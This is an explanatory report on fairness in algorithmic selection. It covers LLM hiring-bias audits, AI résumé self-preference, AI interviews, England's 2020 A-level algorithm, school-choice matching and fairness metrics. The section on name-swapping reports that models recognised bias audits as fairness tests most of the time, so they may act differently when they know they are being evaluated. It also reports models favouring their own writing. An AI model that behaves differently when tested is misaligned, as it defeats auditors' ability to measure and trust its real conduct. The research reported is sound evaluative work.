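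Most later tests of models that judge applicants directly have not found this pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) based their test on Kline and colleagues' experiment. They gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap.

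The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models caused the change. But they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't show that older models in general favored white men.

Many applicants can also be treated differently even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favor of Black names, gave different answers to two applicants with the same qualifications in about 15 percent of pairs. Most of these differences canceled out in the average, leaving a gap of 3 points.

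Other recent studies found either a similar preference or no reliable difference between groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models favored Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates when the prompt included realistic details, and that telling the models to avoid bias did not prevent this. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found that white men's names scored lowest wherever there was a consistent difference in hiring. The effect was less than a third of the typical variation between repeated runs of the same request. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups in hiring,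 lending and medical triage was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Models that estimate pay can still favor men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. Every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 2.8 percent higher for the male versions. But the versions also differed in wording, describing men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic." Keita and colleagues then made the wording identical for 300 of the résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

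So a model might be more likely to recommend interviewing the bookkeeper because she is a woman, and also suggest paying her less. An earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues, which Vohra and Ravikiran cite, found both effects in the same models. One possible explanation is that the salary estimates reflect real pay gaps in the text that models learn from, while developers have concentrated on preventing unfair rejections.

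### How far name-swapping resembles real use

Models can often detect when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same résumé under four names, each associated with a different racial group, and asked for a ranking with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time. In a separate session, they asked the models what such a request was for, and the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. Ties in such an obvious test are therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants.

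The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so they may have given ties simply because the résumés were otherwise the same. The researchers therefore hid the comparison by placing the matched candidates among others of varying quality. The models then called it a bias test only 2 percent of the time and still showed no reliable difference between racial groups. This is better evidence that the newer models have little bias based on names. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or gender. This matters because an employer has to list real applicants in some order.

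The tests are also much simpler than real screening. Gao and colleagues gave each model a short profile and the job's title, company, location and date, and required a one-word answer. An employer's software would normally see a full job description and the employer's own instructions. Most of these studies test the underlying models, not the products that employers buy, such as the Workday software that is now the subject of a discrimination lawsuit.

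Statistical mistakes can also exaggerate bias. In an early draft of their paper, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same request, and mistook the wider spread for substantial bias. The spread of six numbers is on average about 2.25 times as wide as the difference between two, even if the model treats all the groups alike.

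A résumé can reveal something about an applicant's background even when the name is hidden. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés with subtle social and cultural clues. The models tended to rank eight groups of applicants in a similar order, with agreement of 0.42 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A more basic limitation is that swapping names keeps the qualifications the same. Software that gives too much weight to unbroken employment will tend to exclude women who have taken time off to raise children. Because it treats men with the same gap the same way, it could pass every name-swapping test and still select far fewer women.

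Despite these problems, software is easier to test than people. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same pairs of applicants, but no recruiter could judge 24,000 pairs without remembering earlier ones. Critics reply that few outsiders can test the software employers actually use. *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* (Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues, 2025), a review of research in several fields, argues that such software can hide inequality because it appears legitimate while its decisions are hard to trace.

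### Résumés written by the same model

Models may also favor text they wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, the major models picked their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. A gap of 67 points means that a model picked its own about 84 percent of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

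This probably exaggerates the effect in practice. The models saw only the two summaries and had to choose between them, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every comparison. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real screening. Eleven models wrote cover letters for real résumés, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators also saw the résumé, the strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters.

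AI wrote all the letters in that study, so it does not test whether models favor their own writing over a person's, which is where Xu and colleagues found the largest bias. Every evaluator gave lower scores to letters from two small models that run on a laptop for free. Part of the advantage therefore goes to applicants with access to better software, whichever model the employer uses.

Research outside hiring also suggests that self-preference is weaker than the early studies indicated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much apparent self-preference came from models' general difficulty in judging answers. Accounting for this removed almost 99 percent of the apparent preference on one set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still favored their own answers on a general knowledge test. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026),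 the preference disappeared when models were not told who had produced the answers, but labels naming the source shifted their scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, found that all eight models in a medical test ranked their own answers higher than other models ranked them, even without labels.

Xu and colleagues reduced the evaluator's preference for AI-written résumés over human-written ones by 17 to 63 percent, either by telling it to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

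### Interviews by AI

The best field evidence for automation comes from interviewing, where software collects information about applicants and people still choose among them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that had about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters decided whom to hire, using the interview and a standardized test.

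The AI interviews increased job offers by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17 percent, although professional recruiters had predicted that they would do worse. The last two figures are almost the same, so the AI interviews seem to have produced more hires without making them stay longer. eWeek reports that nearly four in five applicants chose the AI when they had a choice. But technical problems disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews done by the AI.

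The experiment may overstate what an employer would gain by having AI interview every applicant. If the number of jobs was fixed, some of the extra offers to applicants interviewed by AI might otherwise have gone to applicants interviewed by humans. The result also may not apply to jobs that need more specialized skills.

### Recruiters who see the software's ranking first

Employers often respond to worries about bias by keeping a person in charge of the decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines how this works at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 résumés for people to contact about jobs. Since 2023, the site has first shown recruiters a list of 100 candidates chosen by software, and they can use the list or skip it. The site hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

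Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 jobs and compared how often women and men were selected from all available résumés. The table gives the impact ratio, which is women's selection rate as a percentage of men's.

| Candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, when recruiters used it | 71% |
| People whom recruiters contacted from that list | 79% |
| People whom the same recruiters found by searching afterwards | 88% |
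| People whom recruiters contacted when they skipped the list | 81% |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a higher share of women from it than they would have by taking the top names. They then found a still higher share of women through their own searches. Overall, the impact ratio was 85 percent when recruiters used the list and 81 percent when they skipped it. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together gave the fairest result.

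The comparison between using and skipping the list is weaker evidence, because recruiters chose whether to use it, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill. Those jobs might have had different ratios anyway. The comparison between the software's top names and the people contacted is more convincing, because it covers the same jobs. But equal rates across the whole database don't prove fairness, because men and women may be qualified for different jobs, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired.

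Reviewers can also become careless or adopt the software's bias. Kaya and Bogers cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel," in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, apparently because they made less effort when the AI was good. They also cite research showing that biased recommendations from a language model changed people's own hiring choices. In another study, researchers balanced the list between men and women before people reviewed it, but gender bias persisted in professions where reviewers had strong preferences.

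After seeing the software's list, Jobindex's recruiters could search the rest of the database, where they found the highest share of women. A recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 250 applications can correct the order of those 20 but will not find the bookkeeper ranked 150th.

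## How grading and admission algorithms rank students

Hiring software usually ranks applicants for one employer at a time, but a public authority can grade or place every pupil in a city or country with a single algorithm. England did this in 2020 for its A-levels, the exams pupils take at about 18 and universities use to select students.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of COVID-19 and promised pupils the grades they would most likely have got. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to give each pupil a grade in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why it relied more on the ranking than on the grades. Teachers are better at judging which of two pupils is stronger than at predicting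 their grades, and the grades they submitted were generous, which would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a year. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so using their grades would have been unfair to pupils at stricter schools.

Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school would get, and the teachers' ranking to decide who got them. For each grade, the model calculated:

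predicted share = school's past share + r × (expected share for this year's pupils − expected share for past pupils)

Each share is the proportion of pupils who get that grade or a higher one. The expected shares come from national data on the A-level results of pupils with similar exam results at 16. The prediction therefore rises if this year's pupils did better at 16 than the school's earlier pupils. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

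In Ofqual's worked example, a school has 35 pupils in a subject, and the model predicts that 7.9 percent of them will get an A*, so the top three in the ranking get one. Four of the school's 89 past pupils had failed, and the model predicts that 3.1 percent will fail this year, so the pupil ranked 35th fails.

Suppose another school has 25 pupils in the subject and has had no A*s in the years the model covers. One pupil, Maya, was in the top tenth of the country at 16, and the other 24 are much like the school's past pupils. In Ofqual's example data, 36 percent of pupils with results like Maya's get an A*. She adds at most 0.36 of an A* to the school's prediction, which rounds to zero. Even if her teachers rank her first and predict an A*, she will get at most an A unless the model's last step raises her grade. That step moved some pupils near a grade boundary up or down to keep the national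 totals on target. At the school with 35 pupils, she would have got an A* by being ranked in the top three.

The model gave each school a nearly fixed number of top grades, based largely on the results of pupils who had already left. Maya and her classmates therefore had to compete with each other for those grades, whereas in a normal year her classmates do not limit her grade.

Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90 percent of pupils. But a pupil can lose a university place over one grade, and Ofqual assumed in these tests that teachers had ranked everyone correctly. Ofqual also found no evidence of bias against any demographic or socioeconomic group. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that a comparison of groups would have missed the real problem, which was the decision to base pupils' grades on their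 school's past results. Maya complains that she could not get an A* when an equally able pupil at another school could, and the average result for her group does not address that complaint.

### Why small classes did better

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few pupils take a subject. Ofqual used only the teachers' grades for classes smaller than 5, only the model for those larger than 15, and a mixture of the two for those in between. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered this year and the total number entered in the past years it used. With 8 pupils this year and 24 in the past, the size is 2 / (1/8 + 1/24) = 12, and the teachers' grades count for 30 percent.

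This made statistical sense, but it favored small classes because the teachers' grades were generous. About 72 percent of schools offering Latin had a class small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 9 percent for mathematics. The share of pupils getting an A or A* exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and 0.4 points in mathematics.

Private schools, which tend to have small classes, also saw the largest increase in top grades.

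| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.9% | 48.6% |
| Secondary comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% |

The private schools gained 4.7 points and the comprehensives 2, but both gains were about a tenth of the starting figure. The colleges, which often teach large classes, gained almost nothing. Class size probably explains much of this, although results for each type of school also change somewhat in a normal year.

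Ofqual considered lowering grades in larger classes to offset the generous grades in small ones. It decided against this because pupils in larger classes would then have got worse grades than the evidence justified. But the value of an A-level grade depends partly on the grades other applicants get, so a pupil in a larger class competing for a university place was worse off when applicants from small classes got higher grades, even if her own grade was accurate.

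### The withdrawal of the model

The model lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised 2.2 percent. On 17 August, the week after pupils got their results, Ofqual's chair announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that Ofqual would award the teachers' grades instead. The next day the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said in *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably put right. A-level pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher than their teachers' grade, according to Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020).

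The final results were therefore even higher than the teachers' grades, which Ofqual had thought implausibly high. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found signs that the teachers' grades had slightly narrowed the gap between pupils in deprived areas and others. Private schools' grades still rose slightly more than those of other schools. Withdrawing the model removed the limit on pupils like Maya but brought back the differences in how generously schools graded, which the model was meant to correct.

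### How deferred acceptance works

Algorithms also assign pupils to schools. Many cities use deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Pupils list schools in order of preference, and each school has a priority order for its applicants.

Suppose three schools have one place each.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
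|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | East |
| Ben | North | East | South |
| Cara | South | North | East |

North's priority order is Cara, Ben, Ana, and South's is Ana, Cara, Ben. East's order will not matter. *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026) describes the general procedure, which here takes four rounds:

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Cara applies to South. North provisionally accepts Ben and rejects Ana.
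2. Ana applies to South, where she has priority over Cara. South accepts Ana and rejects Cara.
3. Cara applies to North, where she has priority over Ben. North accepts Cara and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to East, which accepts him. No rejected pupil is left to apply anywhere, so the places become final.

Nobody has lost a place to someone with lower priority at that school. Under an older procedure called immediate acceptance, schools' first acceptances are final, so South would have kept Cara, and Ana would have ended up at East despite having the highest priority at South. That gives families a reason to put a safe school first instead of the one they like best. With deferred acceptance, a pupil who can list every school never gains by hiding her real preferences.

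But all three pupils got their second choice. Ana and Cara would both get their first choice if they swapped places. The procedure rules out this swap because Ben has priority over Ana at North, even though he would be at East either way.

Deferred acceptance can also produce unfair results, because it respects whatever priorities schools set, fair or not. If North gave first priority to poorer pupils and only Ana qualified, she would get North, Cara would get South and Ben would still get East. If North instead gave priority to pupils who lived nearby, the same procedure would favor families who could afford a home in the area.

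### Lottery numbers in New York City

New York City uses deferred acceptance for its public middle and high schools, and more than 120,000 pupils take part. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, explain that schools often sort applicants into broad priority groups, such as siblings of current pupils, residents of a certain zone or children from low-income families. A random lottery number then determines the order within each group. The lottery number can matter even at schools that assess their applicants. One school gave the maximum score to every applicant who submitted an essay, so the scores did not distinguish between them.

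Each pupil in New York has one lottery number for all schools. A city could instead draw a separate number for each school, so that one bad draw would not hurt a pupil everywhere. But separate draws could by chance produce the priorities in the example above, and Ana and Cara would miss their first choices for no good reason. If one number decides everything, the pupil with the best number gets her favorite school, the next gets his favorite among the remaining places, and so on, so no two pupils will want to swap. A better designed lottery might improve on both methods. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) gives an example in which every pupil's chances are at least as good as with ordinary random tie-breaking.

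Since 2022, the city has told pupils their lottery number before they apply. This helps a pupil with a bad number avoid wasting choices on schools she can't get into. But Naghizadeh and Wang show it can also make the overall result worse, because a pupil with a good number may apply to a popular school she only slightly prefers and take the place of someone who wanted it much more. Their proofs assume that each pupil applies to only one school, though they found the same problem in simulations with longer lists.

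New York no longer limits how many programs a pupil can list, but few families can research hundreds of them. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) gives an example of a pupil who lists one school, is rejected and gets no place, while another school has an empty seat. If she adds a second school, she gets in there but displaces another pupil from his first choice. Good advice to one family can therefore leave another worse off.

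### A trial of personalized recommendations

Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, tested whether better advice could get more pupils into high-performing high schools in New York. They focused on middle schools that send few pupils to such schools. These middle schools taught about a third of the pupils entering high school but supplied only 11.5 percent of the pupils at high-performing high schools. More than half of their pupils had at least a 99 percent chance of getting into a suitable program within 45 minutes of home.

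Recommending a program makes it harder to get into. In simulations using the previous year's applications, the researchers recommended every suitable program to every eligible pupil and assumed that a fifth would follow the advice. Only 70 percent of the pupils who applied to a recommended program got in, and the rate was 52 percent for those with just one suitable program nearby.

Chiang and colleagues therefore limited how many pupils would hear about each program. They simulated the match repeatedly, adjusting the limits until each program would still accept at least 80 percent of the applicants who had started with very good chances, and then spread the recommendations over as many pupils as possible. In the simulations, this reduced recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175 but raised the number of pupils who got into a recommended program from 1,597 to 1,744. Among pupils with only one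 suitable program nearby, the success rate rose to 76 percent.

The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 15 programs in the 2025–26 admissions cycle, raising the target from 80 to 95 percent to be cautious. The city emailed personalized recommendations to the families of 444 pupils, while another 822 pupils got only the usual messages. To compare the groups, the researchers worked out which programs they would have recommended to the second.

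| Result | Received recommendations | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Listed a recommended program | 16.4% | 10.5% |
| Got a place at one | 5.6% | 3.3% |

The emails clearly changed applications (p = 0.011). The evidence that they changed where pupils got in is weaker (p = 0.071), and the difference is only about ten of the 444 pupils. No pupil who received the emails was rejected by a recommended program. Those who listed one but were not placed in it got into a program they had ranked higher, so the lower figure for places does not mean that the advice misled them. It is unclear whether pupils who got into a recommended program were better off. In a survey, the most common reason for ignoring a recommendation was that the program did not match the pupil's interests.

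The emails did not create any places. Chiang and colleagues protected applicants with very good chances of admission, but allowed the extra applications to displace those with weaker chances. They estimate that even if all 4,982 eligible pupils followed the advice, the 15 programs could safely take 873 of them. A larger increase would require more places at good schools.

### Software that reads university applications

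American universities mostly choose their own students instead of using a central match, and some now use AI to help assess applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology as examples. Colleges also use software to predict which applicants would enroll if admitted, which helps them plan class sizes and allocate scholarship money. These predictions don't measure ability, and a college that used them to choose students could favor rich applicants, who are more likely to accept offers from elite colleges.

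The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses AI to assess the writing style and grammar of applicants' essays and the difficulty of the courses on their transcripts. Its software was grading essays on a scale of 1 to 4 before ChatGPT existed (Shimabukuro, 2026). The university faced heavy criticism after its student newspaper revealed the practice, and it then described the practice more fully on its website (Fortune, 2025). NACAC, an association of admissions counselors, has since added AI to its ethics guide and urges colleges to be transparent. The guide is only advisory, whereas the European Union is introducing legal duties for such software.

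Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader in the fall of 2025 and expected it to help release decisions a month earlier. Briefly's *AI may be scoring your college essay* quotes the official in charge, Juan Espinoza, who argues that AI is more consistent than human readers because it doesn't get tired or have bad days. This is an advantage, since an applicant's score should not depend on when someone reads her essay. But if the software rewards polished prose, it will also consistently favor applicants who paid for help with their essays.

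Some researchers think software could also find good applicants whom admissions staff overlook, according to Chalkbeat's *Can AI Someday Help Universities Sort Through College Essays?* Applerouth's *AI Will Soon Be Reading Your College Admissions Essays* describes a study in which admissions officers scored 3,000 essays for seven qualities, such as leadership and teamwork. The researchers trained a model on these scores and applied it to 300,000 essays from 2008–09. Applicants whose essays showed leadership were more likely to graduate within six years. However, the model learned what counts as leadership from the officers, including any prejudices they had.

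Those applicants also wrote their essays long before chatbots. Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical score in 2024, as Zahra (2024) reports in *AI Is Taking Over College Admissions*, though it still reads them as part of the whole application. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college, which found that the language of the essays became more similar after AI tools appeared in 2022. Poorer applicants were more likely to submit AI-written essays, perhaps because richer ones can pay for a tutor instead. A college that marks down writing that sounds like AI could therefore penalize poorer applicants for using it without detecting the help that richer applicants got from tutors.

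## Fairness rules built into a ranking

A college that suspects its scores favor richer applicants can replace the scores, or it can keep them and correct the order they produce. Computer scientists have proposed many rules for correcting the order. Some guarantee places near the top for a group, some divide recruiters' attention, and others compare the mistakes a selector makes about each group.

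### A minimum number in every top segment

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that sets a minimum number of candidates from a protected group among the first two names, the first three, and so on down the list. A minimum for the whole list isn't enough, because recruiters stop reading at different points. In January 2017 XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, listed one woman among its top ten economists and one among its top ten copywriters. The economist was first and the copywriter seventh, so a recruiter who read only five names would have seen a woman in one search but not in the other.

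The user of FA\*IR chooses a target share for the protected group and a significance level. A list passes if the order of the groups could plausibly have come from tossing a coin for each position, with heads representing a member of the protected group. If the target is one half, the coin is a fair one. Four tosses give no heads 6.25 percent of the time, so at a significance level of 10 percent, a top four with nobody from the protected group fails. Three tosses give no heads 12.5 percent of the time, so a top three with nobody from the group passes. The same calculation gives the minimum number of protected candidates for longer lists.

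| Top segment | Minimum from the protected group |
|---|---|
| First 3 | 0 |
| First 4 | 1 |
| First 7 | 2 |
| First 9 | 3 |
| First 10 | 3 |
| First 12 | 4 |

The minimums are well below half because a fair coin often gives fewer heads than tails.

Suppose the imaginary college applies these minimums to applicants from schools that don't coach for the exam. Two of them rank in its top ten, third and eighth. The algorithm fills each position with the best remaining applicant, unless the table requires someone from the protected group. The top seven must contain two, so the applicant in eighth place moves up to seventh. The top nine must contain three, so the next-best applicant from these schools, who was 13th, takes ninth place. The applicant who was tenth, with 71 marks, drops out of the top ten.

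The algorithm never changes the order within each group, so the only people who lose are those it places below someone with a lower score. Zehlike and colleagues prove that, among lists that meet the minimums and keep this order, theirs has the smallest gap in score between the best candidate left out and a weaker one who gets in.

Checking every segment gives a list more chances to fail. Even a list generated by coin tosses would miss at least one minimum in its top ten about 13 percent of the time. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the significance level for each check, to about 3 percent for a list of 40, which makes the requirements slightly looser than those in the table.

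The coin-toss rule also doesn't account for the pool shrinking as candidates are chosen. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin tosses with something like drawing names from a hat. Suppose 10 of 20 candidates belong to the protected group and ten are selected. The coin-toss rule requires at least three from the group. Ten names drawn from the hat would include three or fewer from the group only 8.9 percent of the time, so the new rule requires at least four. The two methods start to differ noticeably when a selector takes more than about a tenth of the pool. The college takes exactly a tenth, so it would still need three.

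The new version also checks the bottom of the list, which matters if a college has a waiting list. In one group of students at an elite university, all the women ranked in roughly the top 70 percent by grades, so everyone below that point was a man. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues found that their test flagged this ranking as unfair, while the coin-toss version did not.

Neither algorithm can determine whether the original order was unjustified. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to know whether it was, and to take the target from a law or a voluntary commitment. In Spain, for example, women must make up at least 40 percent of the candidates in larger voting districts.

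### Sharing out exposure

A list can meet these minimums and still give one group much less attention, because readers look mostly at the first few names. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, try to share out the attention itself. They use a standard estimate of how it falls with position:

exposure at position j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

In their example, a website ranks six job seekers by relevance, the share of employers who would find each one suitable.

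| Position | Candidate | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women get 45 percent less attention, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower.

No single order can make the averages equal, because whichever group has first place will always have the higher average exposure. The website can instead show half the employers a list of the six candidates that alternates between men and women, starting with a man, and show the other half one that starts with a woman. Both groups then have an average exposure of 0.55. Singh and Joachims measure the loss to employers by multiplying each candidate's relevance by their exposure and adding up the results. This total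 falls by only 0.4 percent.

The total falls so little because the candidates are almost equally relevant. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would produce the same alternating lists, but the total would fall by about 21 percent. Singh and Joachims also describe a rule that makes each group's exposure proportional to its relevance. In the original example, this rule would give the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54.

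Randomizing works best for a website with many employers. A company with one vacancy sees only one of the two lists, and the woman at the top of one list may be second on the other. The rule also doesn't reduce differences in attention within a group, so the third man still gets far less attention than the first, who is barely more relevant. Singh and Joachims note that the women's lower relevance could come from prejudice among 3 percent of employers, a bias their method isn't designed to correct.

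### Why fairness measures conflict

The remaining measures compare how often a selector is right about each group. Suppose two groups of 100 people each take a test for a job. In the first group 40 are qualified, and in the second 20 are. In each group, the test passes 80 percent of qualified people and 10 percent of unqualified people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
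| Unqualified people who pass | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
| Everyone who passes | 38 | 24 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 84% | 67% |

The test has equal error rates, so a qualified person has the same chance of passing in either group. But it fails predictive parity, which requires that people who pass be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that in hiring, this means the people hired from each group should turn out equally well. Here, 84 percent of those who passed in the first group are qualified, compared with 67 percent in the second. An employer who notices this difference has a reason to trust a pass from the first group more, which would hurt the 16 qualified people who passed in the second.

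Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this conflict follows from simple arithmetic. If q is the share of a group who are qualified, and v is the share of those passing who are qualified, then:

share of unqualified who pass = q/(1 − q) × (1 − v)/v × share of qualified who pass

If the employer wants v to be 84 percent in both groups and still passes 80 percent of qualified people, the formula shows that 10 percent of unqualified people in the first group would pass, compared with 3.75 percent in the second. Unqualified people in the first group would therefore be almost three times as likely to pass. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) states more generally that an employer can combine predictive parity with equal chances for qualified people only by treating unqualified people in the two groups unequally.

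Equal selection rates, often called demographic parity, conflict with predictive parity too. To match the first group's 38 passes, the employer would have to pass 38 people from the second group, where only 20 are qualified. Even if all 20 passed, just 53 percent of the 38 would be qualified.

This problem became widely known through COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The developer replied that defendants labeled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white. Chouldechova found that the data supported both claims. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, no tool that satisfied the developer's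 measure could also have had equal error rates for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. Applied to hiring, their three conditions are:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60 percent are qualified.
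- Balance for the qualified: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the unqualified: unqualified people also have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the same share of each group is qualified.

The example shows why. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, in both groups. Then:

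- First group: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4, so x = 0.67 × (1 − y)
- Second group: 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2, so x = 0.25 × (1 − y)

Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every qualified person scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. The result also applies to scores that people give.

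So an employer whose applicants differ in this way has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and critics can always find a measure that the test fails. Better information about applicants and better schooling for the second group both reduce the conflict. The employer should also check how it decided who was qualified. If it relied on biased performance ratings, the two groups may not really differ, and a test that satisfies any of these measures except equal selection rates could reproduce the bias.

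### When a rule improves selection and when it costs accuracy

Whether a fairness rule lowers the quality of those selected depends on why the groups' scores differ. The imaginary college's two bell curves have averages of 56 marks for well-funded schools and 50 for the rest. If the groups are equally large, a single cutoff of about 71 admits people with an average mark of 76.8. If the college instead admits the same share of each group without adding places, the cutoffs become about 74 and 68, and the average falls to 76.1.

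If the six marks reflect better preparation, the rule has lowered the average quality of those admitted by 0.7 marks. If they came from coaching that taught no mathematics, the college should subtract them before comparing applicants. The rule then raises the average real quality of those admitted by about 0.7 marks, because it puts people of equal ability on the same side of the cutoff. The college can't tell from the marks alone which case it is in, so it needs outside evidence, such as how the students do later.

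Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study a weaker requirement called the Rooney Rule. The National Football League introduced it in 2002, telling teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. In the model, a committee unknowingly divides every minority candidate's real potential by the same number, then picks the finalists who look best. If that number is 1.5, a minority candidate with a potential of 12 appears to have a potential of 8 and loses to someone with a potential of 9. Replacing that person with the minority candidate would improve the group of finalists, but the same replacement would make it worse if the best minority candidate had a potential of 7.5.

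Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when the rule's gains outweigh its losses on average. They assume that potential follows a power law, in which a few candidates are far better than everyone else. Suppose there are two finalists, the groups are equally large, and one candidate in t² has a potential of at least t. By their formula, the rule then helps only if the committee divides minority candidates' potential by more than about 1.85, and so sees less than about 54% of it. If there is only one minority applicant for every four others, the rule never helps in this example, however biased the committee is. Other distributions give different thresholds. The model also leaves out other reasons for the rule, such as changing the committee's beliefs.

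Equal selection rates also help in the model by Emelianov and colleagues, where a selector ranks people on raw scores that are noisier for one group. Requiring equal rates takes places from the noisier group, so it could reduce a minority's share if the minority has the noisier scores.

The result is less clear when the selector interviews a shortlist and learns everyone's true quality before choosing. Emelianov and colleagues show that equal rates on the shortlist still help if it is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or if it is very long. At lengths in between, the rule can do some harm, though much less than the good it does in the other cases. A selector who already allows for the noise may gain nothing from the rule.

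### Fair selection repeated over generations

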